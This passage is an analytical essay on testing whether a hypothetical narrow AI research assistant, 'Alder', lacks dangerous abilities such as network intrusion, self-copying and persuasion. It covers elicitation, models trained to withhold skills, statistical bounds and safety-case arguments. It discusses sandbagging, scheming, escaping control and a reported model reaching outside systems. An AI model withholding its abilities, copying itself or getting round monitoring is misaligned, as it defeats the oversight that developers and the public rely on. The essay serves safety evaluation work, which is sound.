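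Repeated attempts cost more but still help current models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six frontier models submit repeated answers to each task. When a task counted as solved if any answer was right, the gains in score ranged from 6.4 points in advanced mathematics to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Feedback helped most on the exam, where scores rose 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they didn't.

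An intruder usually gets this kind of feedback, since a login either works or doesn't. A test that gives Alder one attempt at each network would therefore be easier to fail than a real intrusion. Persuasion is different, because a clumsy first attempt may make the other person suspicious.

### Larger budgets

A model also needs enough tokens to finish. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the frontier time horizon on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, measured at an 80 percent success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures on that network.

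AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

Bigger token budgets don't help on every task. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, scores on a medical benchmark rose by only 0.3 points. In advanced mathematics, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. If so, tests with small budgets are most likely to miss Alder's skill at intrusion and self-copying, where it can check at once whether a command worked.

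### Agent software

Studies of agent software disagree about how much it matters. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three kinds of agent software on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning. On the harder tasks, the choice of software changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, excluding attempts affected by a software fault. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their software, but Opus gained the most of the Anthropic models on these tasks. Opus did worst there with the simplest software, which also had a different web tool, so some of the 28 points may come from the tool.

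*Beyond the Model* (2026) finds, as Starace expected, that the advantage of complex agent software on programming tasks generally shrinks as models improve. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used programming agents, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On a set of 45 hard tasks, changing the software altered the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same software.

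These averages may not hold for a single model, though. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether Alder will be an exception, so it makes sense to try all the available agent software and use the best score.

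None of these experiments measured skills at which models nearly always fail. A gap between 70 and 79 percent is weak evidence of whether better software would take Alder from 4 percent to 13. That increase would matter far more, because Alder's ceiling for intrusion is 5 percent.

### How much retraining restores

Fine-tuning takes the most effort. To test how well it works when a skill is known to be present, Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, to withhold skills they had. They then measured how much of the original performance fine-tuning restored.

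Fine-tuning a model on one good worked example was often enough to recover most of its skill in programming and mathematics. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject usually also restored performance in the other subjects where the model had learned to withhold it.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the examples. When a weaker model wrote them, the retrained model did better than that weaker model but often stayed well below its own full ability, however many examples it saw. On one task, explaining mistakes in code, it fell far short even with good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers. It recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining mistakes, but did worse in mathematics, where the models' first answers were so poor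 that there was little success to reinforce.

This suggests spending Alder's budget on good examples before buying many. If a professional needs a day to produce one complete intrusion into a practice network, 500 examples would take about 4,000 hours. The evaluator could first train separate copies of Alder on 1, 10 and 100 examples. If one example raised Alder above its ceiling, the claim of inability would have failed and the evaluator could stop.

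Reinforcement learning is promising for intrusion, since Alder already succeeds 4 percent of the time. It is less informative for self-copying if Alder never succeeds, because the training would have no successes to reinforce and would fail whether or not Alder had the skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues caution that the skills their models withheld may have been unusually easy to restore. They had first trained most of the models on the tasks, which probably made the skills easier to bring out. In a toy experiment, models that had learned to withhold a skill from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models that learned to withhold it later. So if 500 good examples fail to bring out a skill, that is considerable evidence that the model lacks it, but not proof. This test also can't be used for skills beyond any human's, because nobody could write good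 examples of them.

### The model and the system around it

What Alder can do also depends on what the company connects it to. Mateusz points out that a model's range of capabilities can grow when developers put it in agent software and shrink when they monitor it, and that the abilities of the whole system determine the system's effects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say that a bare model and an agent built on it differ in the information they receive, the actions they can take, how they interact with their surroundings and their internal processing. They focus on how agents tend to behave, but each difference could also affect what an agent can do.

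Suppose an intrusion has four steps, and Alder succeeds at each of the first three 90 percent of the time but at the last only 5 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, its success rate for the whole intrusion is 0.9³ × 0.05, or about 3.6 percent, which is below the ceiling. If a search tool finds published code that performs the last step 80 percent of the time, the success rate rises to 58 percent, though the model hasn't changed.

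Search can do this in practice. Liu and Han gave DeepSeek and Qwen models web access in early runs, and in 71 percent of attempts the models fetched the published fix for the programming problem they were supposed to solve. Liu and Han discarded those runs because they wanted to measure programming, but someone testing for an excluded skill should keep them. If Alder will have web access at work, it doesn't matter whether it invented a method of breaking in or downloaded one.

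A second model can supply a skill in the same way. Suppose Alder writes unconvincing emails, but the company's server also runs a general-purpose chatbot that writes very persuasive ones. If Alder can send the chatbot a request, the system has the chatbot's skill at persuasion, and the low score Alder got alone is irrelevant. Alder could also train a model to help it, since its job involves training models of up to 3 billion parameters.

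The evaluator therefore has to test the whole system the company will deploy, including search, code execution and every other model Alder can reach. These tests are worth running twice, once with the company's monitoring and restrictions on and once with them off. Mateusz notes that such measures work only if the model isn't capable enough to get around them.

### What a run of failures can prove

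Suppose that, after all this elicitation, Alder fails every one of n independent attempts at self-copying. If its true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 failures, the bound on Alder's success rate is about 3 percent. At a success rate of 3 percent, the probability of at least one success in another 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. So even after failing all 100 tests, Alder could still be very likely to succeed at least once in the next 100 attempts.

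| Failures without a success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The last column depends on the ratio of attempts to tests. To keep the chance of any success below about 3 percent, the evaluator needs 100 clean tests for every attempt Alder could make in use. If Alder can make only one attempt, 100 tests are enough. If it can try every night for a year, 100 tests are far too few.

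At AISI's average of $10 per run, 3,000 runs would cost about $30,000, which many companies could afford. Building 3,000 different tasks would be much harder, and repeating a few tasks isn't an adequate substitute. Suppose Alder fails 100 times in each of 30 practice data centres, for 3,000 failures in total. If Alder could reliably escape from some kinds of data centre and never from others, the evaluator would in effect have only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the share of data centres Alder could escape from would be 9.5 percent.

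Even 3,000 different tasks support a bound only for tasks like them. If all the practice data centres run the same operating system, the bound doesn't cover a data centre that runs another. It also applies only to the tools and limits used in the tests, so failures at 2 million tokens can't establish a bound for runs of 50 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

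The calculation assumes no successes, so the evaluator must not dismiss one as a fluke. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of its runs solved it, which was reasonable for comparing generations of models. But for an excluded skill, one genuine success shows the model can do it.

### Leaving a margin

Elicitation will probably improve after the tests end. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures take effect below the capability level considered hazardous.

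Past improvements give a rough idea of how big the buffer should be. Starace cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot. Its odds of success rose from 0.49 to 1.65, a factor of about 3.3. If future methods increased Alder's odds of breaking into a network by the same factor, a success rate of 1.6 percent today would become about 5 percent. To leave room for that, the evaluator would have to show that today's rate is below 1.6 percent, which takes about 190 straight failures, compared with 59 for the original ceiling.

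In a more worrying example from AISI, a model's success rate rises from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million. That multiplies the odds of success by about eight, so the same reasoning would require about 465 clean failures. An evaluator who has already tested at 50 million tokens has accounted for that improvement and can use a smaller margin. Either factor is only a guess when applied to another skill. A missing skill may not improve at all, or one new tool might multiply its odds of success by far more than eight.

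### When to stop and when to start again

More elicitation is always possible, so the company should decide beforehand what would count as enough. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more computing still brings harder tasks within a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar test based on the last doubling of the token limit. If y is the score as a percentage, they calculate

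g = (y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2

and call the remaining growth weak when g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. If Alder breaks into 3 percent of networks with 25 million tokens and 3.5 percent with 50 million, g is about 1.7. The score is still rising, so the evaluator should raise the limit again.

This rule can fail when the score is zero, because the score can stay at zero until the budget is large enough for a first success, as it did on AISI's simulated network. The budget should therefore also match the length of the task. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. It has tested this only in cybersecurity and software engineering, and individual tasks vary widely. Even so, Alder's practice networks take a professional a day, so failures at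 a few hundred thousand tokens would be almost no evidence that the ability is missing.

Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail. The lowest point is a good place to stop for an efficient estimate. It is less suitable for a safety threshold, because an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay more, and because cost per success can't be calculated when there are no successes.

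The company should also check how good its testers are. It could train a copy of Alder to withhold a harmless skill, such as solving chess puzzles, and ask the testers to find out what the copy can do. If they can't uncover its chess skill, their failure to find skill at intrusion in Alder isn't very reassuring.

The company's staff know Alder best, but they presumably want it to pass. Outside evaluators have less reason to want that, although they often have less money, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges. Both groups should test Alder, and the company could pay the outsiders a bonus for each excluded skill they bring out. The outsiders would need more access than a chat window gives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evaluators testing models without refusal training, giving them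 tools and making small changes to their weights so that they don't underestimate what the models can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks researchers to report techniques that didn't work, and those reports would be a large part of the evidence about Alder.

A result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test, so the company needs rules for testing again. These are invented ones for Alder:

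| Change | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| Any further training | Every test |
| A new tool, permission or model that Alder can use | All tests of excluded skills |
| A higher limit on tokens, time or attempts | Every test that used the old limit |
| A newly published technique that raises scores on similar tasks | Tests of the excluded skills it might improve |
| A routine update to the agent software | A small sample, with the full set every three months |

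The last rule is a compromise. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular programming agents release more than two updates a day, and that 35 consecutive releases of one agent brought no significant gain for a fixed model. Testing everything after each update would be impossible and mostly wasteful. But Liu and Han also calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen percentage points only about half the time, while 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five. A quick check after an update could therefore easily miss an increase from 4 percent to 13 percent, and Alder might spend up to three months above its ceiling before the full tests revealed it.

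## Whether "narrow" can carry a safety argument

To justify using Alder, the company has to show how its test results support a claim about safety. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber won't steal it if he is an infant (inability), if he is in jail (control) or if he wouldn't take it even when he could (trustworthiness). In the fourth kind, deference, people believe the diamond is secure because the head of a competent security service says so.

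A narrow assistant is supposed to be safe in the way an infant is, because it is unable to do serious harm. An inability argument is attractive because it holds wherever the system ends up, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. It also doesn't depend on knowing the system's goals.

### From a top claim to a test result

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for computer attacks. At the top is the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template breaks this down in stages until each remaining claim is specific enough to test:

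1. The developer lists threat models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the AI helps someone without expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
2. For each threat model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe to run and should predict success at the real thing. Here they are exercises in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system.
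3. The developer sets a threshold. The AI must not help a novice do as well on these exercises as a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. The developer runs the tests, some with people using the AI and some with the AI working alone, and documents the results and the elicitation.

Each stage depends on a further claim, for example that the list of threat models is adequate or that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also record defeaters, which are known ways a step could fail. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list of threat models could omit them. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly. An attacker may have better training examples than the evaluator, such as a private database of software flaws.

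Nobody can write proxy tasks for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on watching for novel attacks after release and taking the model offline if one appears. That is sensible, but it's a form of control, so even this model inability argument must be combined with another kind of argument to cover unlisted harms.

In the template, Goemans and colleagues also suggest testing at least the easiest threat models as a shortcut, because a system that can't manage those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This inference is weaker for a narrow model than for a general one, because a narrow model may fail easy tasks and solve hard ones, as the letter-series programs did.

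Clymer and colleagues say the developer must also show that the system will remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it. A model that couldn't design a biological weapon might work out the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. The developer must also show that the testers are about as good at inventing harmful strategies as malicious users and the AI itself. Showing that the AI plans badly could support the comparison between the testers and the AI, but this is a difficult argument to make for a research assistant, whose work involves planning.

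They rate arguments from capability tests as strong evidence when the system falls far short of the dangerous level, but as weak in scalability, meaning that they won't work for very capable systems. They say an AI that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

### What changed in 2026

The 2024 papers were mostly sketches. Since then, outsiders have examined a worked example, Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. According to the argument, the model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and tests indicate that it lacks at least one of them.

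*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six people who reviewed this case for about a day a week over three months. They praised the case's clarity but disputed its first step. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, but no stealth.

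These were accidents rather than schemes, so they don't prove that a scheming AI could cause severe harm without stealth, but they show that such harm doesn't always require it. An analyst who lists the abilities needed for harm can be wrong about which abilities are needed, as well as about how the harm would happen.

The reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. By that standard, the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that matters in actual use. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or a company with about 185,000 employees. For Alder, the company would have to settle these questions before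 testing, or its results might apply to a system it never uses.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make the broader criticism that AI developers have tended to start with a finished model, fail to find anything wrong and then argue that it is safe. In other industries, a safety case begins during design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of many engineering decisions, and the tests before release are one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also object that Goemans's template attaches evidence directly to its claim about novel attacks, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

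One reply is that aircraft engineers choose what an engine will do, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do after training it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that the safety argument should be updated continually from new tests. It also points out that companies often build on models that other companies maintain and may change without notice. If Alder's company did this, Alder could gain an ability without its own staff changing anything.

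Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want decision-makers to list the simplifications in an argument and justify each as true enough for the decision. Alder's specification contains several, including the assumption that a skill is either present or absent. This may be true enough for copying weights, which either works or doesn't. It is less suitable for persuasion, where even a slightly better talker may succeed given more attempts.

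### The argument for Alder

The next table sets out Alder's inability argument as a tree with one top claim and six supporting claims. All results are invented, and most come from the earlier tests.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: Alder can't cause a catastrophe, even if it or a user tries | All six claims below | One false claim can open a path |
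| 1. The three threat paths cover every way Alder could do it | Separate teams search for hazards and find nothing new | No search can prove the list complete |
| 2. Alder can't break into computers and copy itself out | 299 different attempts at the full copying sequence, all failures | With 500 examples, Alder breaks into 21% of practice networks, so the claim depends entirely on self-copying |
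| 3. Alder can't persuade people to give it money, access or authority | Experiments that measure people's opinions, before and after Alder trains on examples | 500 examples raised its success at negotiation from 19% to 46% |
| 4. Alder can't find better ways to train AI | Trials of its best methods on models 100 times larger | Few organisations can afford the trials |
| 5. Alder's failures reflect what it can't do | Elicitation records, outside testers and checks of its internal activity | Alder's work teaches it what tests look like |
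| 6. Alder will stay this way while the company uses it | Fixed tools and permissions, with new tests after each change | Alder isn't yet good enough at research, so the company plans to train it further |

Some of the claims are weaker than others. The self-copying claim could still hold if the 299 attempts really are different and Alder didn't recognise them as tests. The persuasion claim is in doubt because negotiation is a related skill but not the one in the specification. There is almost no evidence for or against the claim about training better AI.

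Alder's poor planning could still support the safety argument, because all three paths require planning. Extended to month-long projects, Alder's fitted curves give it about a 5 percent chance of success in research and 0.2 percent elsewhere. Since the ceiling is 1 percent, poor planning might block intrusion and persuasion, but it wouldn't block training better AI, which is itself a research project. The 0.2 percent figure is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from tasks of at most 32 hours.

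Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. As with the missing skills, confidence falls with each claim added. If the company is 95 percent sure of each of the six claims, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 74 percent sure of all six. To be 99.9 percent sure of all six, it would need to be about 99.98 percent sure of each. Even if the argument failed, a catastrophe would still require Alder or a user to attempt the harm and succeed.

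### Using general narrowness to cover what the list omits

The first claim in the tree is the hardest to support. The company could try to avoid it by making a different top claim, that Alder is narrow. If "narrow" meant that Alder could do nothing well except interpretability and evaluations, the claim would rule out even harms that nobody had listed. But it would be nearly impossible to test, because the list of other things Alder might be able to do is endless. The company could instead test the claim that Alder can't break into networks, persuade people or train better AI, but this wouldn't rule out harm from a fourth ability.

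A more modest approach is to keep the list and use general narrowness as supporting evidence. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Alder has a dangerous ability missing from the list. It tests Alder in 30 unrelated fields, and Alder does badly in all of them. If an assistant without such an ability is three times as likely to get this result as an assistant with one, the chance falls to about 8 percent. The chance stays at 20 percent if both are equally likely to get it.

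Which of these is closer depends on the hidden ability. Alder's failure at law, cookery and medieval history provides very little evidence about whether it could sabotage the software that other AI systems run on, because that ability would probably come from its skill at programming. The company should worry most about unlisted abilities close to research, and tests in distant fields are least informative about those.

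Failure in some fields is evidence about other fields only if abilities are correlated. Benchmark scores for existing models are, with a typical correlation of about 0.73. But if every pair of abilities had that correlation, and scores followed a bell curve, a model that scored two standard deviations below average in nine fields should score about 1.9 below average at research. A narrow assistant with those nine scores that scored two above average at research would exceed the prediction by about seven times the prediction's own standard deviation. Finding that an assistant is narrow would therefore be very strong evidence that the usual correlations don't apply to it. The company couldn't then use those correlations to argue that Alder must also be bad in the fields the company hadn't tested.

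Narrowness can still be useful evidence if the company knows why Alder lacks an ability, because the reason may cover more than the tests did. If the company had filtered every text on computer security out of the pre-training data, Alder would be weaker at attacks that nobody had listed as well as at the listed ones. A very small model would have less room for any difficult skill. Feakins and colleagues want this kind of evidence from design, and it supports a general claim better than another 30 failures would. The company didn't filter Alder's pre-training data this way, so it can't use this argument yet.

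A developer could also try to show that Alder lacks an ability that every catastrophe requires. DeepMind tried this with stealth and situational awareness. Long-range planning is the best candidate for Alder, though a user could do the planning and give Alder short tasks. This kind of argument covers paths to catastrophe that nobody has listed, but someone has to show that every catastrophe really does require the ability. The reviewers cast doubt on DeepMind's version using only two old accidents.

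General narrowness can therefore somewhat reduce the worry about unlisted abilities, especially when it has a known cause, but I would be wary of any safety case that relied mainly on it.

### Does research ability bring dangerous ability with it?

Everything so far assumes that a good research assistant could be narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, disagree. They think the same reasoning that solves hard research problems makes a system dangerous. A researcher has to keep a distant goal in mind, notice obstacles, find unexpected ways around them and drop whatever isn't working. Training that rewards success at hard problems strengthens these habits, which are just as useful for escaping human control.

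Richard Ngo, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, offered a reason for hope in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. Evolution did very little to prepare human brains for science but a lot to prepare them for dealing with other people, so it might be much easier to build an AI that is as good at science as Einstein than one that is equally good at taking over the world. The reply is that people do science with general problem-solving abilities that evolved for other purposes, and an AI that acquired such abilities through science could use them for other purposes too.

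Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on this theory of reasoning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization" and that one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. He is mainly discussing whether the values people teach an AI will carry over to new situations, but the same gap affects capabilities. Nobody can calculate from Alder's training how far its skills will spread, so the company has to measure them one at a time.

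He also says that an AI doesn't have to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous. It "just needs to surpass enough of them". A system with large gaps could still have a dangerous combination of abilities, so finding weaknesses in Alder doesn't show that it's safe. There is still some reason for optimism, because the abilities that make a system useful might differ from those that make it dangerous. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research in particular if it concentrated on that. This suggests that developers can raise one ability more than others, though not that they can keep the others low.

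Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people can get very advanced AI from a collection of services that each perform a bounded task. One service might propose experiments, another might run them and a third might look for errors. No single system needs lasting goals, even if the collection can do research as well as any human. A service with a limited job may still need broad knowledge, as a translation service needs to know a lot about the world.

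Drexler's proposal answers the claim that research needs one persistent agent, but it doesn't show that the services as a whole would be unable to do harm. If together they can design experiments and write any software, someone could connect them for another purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares could add that whatever directs the services towards a difficult result is doing the dangerous reasoning.

Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about timing. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. It can suggest ideas and find flaws in them well before it can take over, and its speed and low cost may make it valuable even while it understands many things less well than people do. He expects developers to train systems on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large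 projects. He accepts that this doesn't solve alignment by itself, since the same systems also speed up work on capabilities. His argument suggests that an inability argument for Alder could work for a period and then stop working.

Aguirre has the most confidence in narrow systems. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, points to programs that are superhuman at games or scientific prediction and took far less computing power to train than general models. He says better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because human physicists can use powerful tools. That is a good argument for narrow tools, but a weaker one for an assistant that does the physicist's job.

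He also concedes some points to the other side. He writes that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. Self-driving cars need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable in unusual situations, even though driving looks like a narrow problem, and research consists largely of unusual situations. One design he expects would devote half of its compute to general training and half to a narrow range of tasks, giving it superhuman skill in that range and nearly human ability elsewhere. Such a system could easily exceed most of Alder's ceilings.

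The three defenders are closer to the critics than they first seem, because none of them needs to claim that an AI able to do all of a top researcher's work could not cause a catastrophe. Drexler's argument relies on how people divide up the work, Christiano's on which abilities arrive first, and Aguirre's partly on human control.

Some observations would help settle the dispute:

- Yudkowsky and Soares would gain support if models trained only on research became much better at planning, intrusion and persuasion without practising them, and if the effect grew as the research became harder.
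- Drexler would gain support if a set of limited services matched a single agent on open-ended research, with people or simple software doing the coordination.
- Christiano would gain support if several generations of AI greatly sped up alignment research while staying far below the level needed for a takeover.
- Aguirre would gain support if a specialist reached expert level in original research and stayed below its ceilings elsewhere, even after training on examples from those fields.

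Existing evidence doesn't settle the question. Training experiments find that skill carries over unevenly between fields, but they mostly use small models and exam questions, not the hard research Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Today's useful assistants fit Christiano's expectation that help would come early, but they are general models, so they can't show whether a specialist would have gained the same dangerous skills. Barrett and colleagues note that when uncertainty is this high, an argument may have to rest on theory because direct measurements aren't available. A developer who needs an inability argument still can't assume that the optimistic theory is right.

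### How developers judge their own models

Developers make narrower claims than any of these. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities and commit the developers to certain precautions if a model reaches one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Amazon's thresholds as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research and development. A research assistant could reach the last of these thresholds just by becoming good at the work it was built to do.

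The system cards that developers publish with their models describe each model's tests and likewise judge each kind of risk separately. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, includes a finding on chemical and biological weapons that doesn't depend on whether the model is narrow in general.

A threshold can also affect a developer's decisions before anyone shows that a model has crossed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers either reported early warnings or admitted that they couldn't rule out a crossing. By December, OpenAI was assuming that its new models could pose a high risk, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025). Saying that a model might have an ability is a much weaker claim than saying that it does, but it is enough to defeat an inability argument, which has to rule the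 ability out.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. An assistant made from a model like that would start out highly capable in one of Alder's excluded skills.

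No leading developer appears to have published a safety case or system card that rests on a model's overall narrowness. This isn't surprising, since their main products are general-purpose and advertised that way. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest, because it tries to rule out a wide range of harms by arguing that the model lacks just two abilities. But claiming that a broad model lacks two specific abilities is very different from claiming that it is narrow.

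### When inability is no longer enough

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on a model's inability to do harm, and later ones to need other arguments as models crossed dangerous thresholds. Alder is already at that point for intrusion, so the company has to use the other arguments in the story of the robber: that its controls would stop Alder, that Alder can be trusted despite its abilities, or eventually that a trustworthy AI adviser has good reason to call it safe.

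Buhl and colleagues warned that these arguments lacked well-established methods and that developers would first depend on them when the stakes were higher. One method, reading models' written reasoning to see what they are doing, may also be getting weaker. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less.

The company doesn't have to make the switch for every harm at once. If the evidence on self-copying holds up, it can keep arguing that Alder can't copy itself while it restricts Alder's network access and has people approve its experiments. It would then need to test whether those restrictions hold up given Alder's ability to break into computers.
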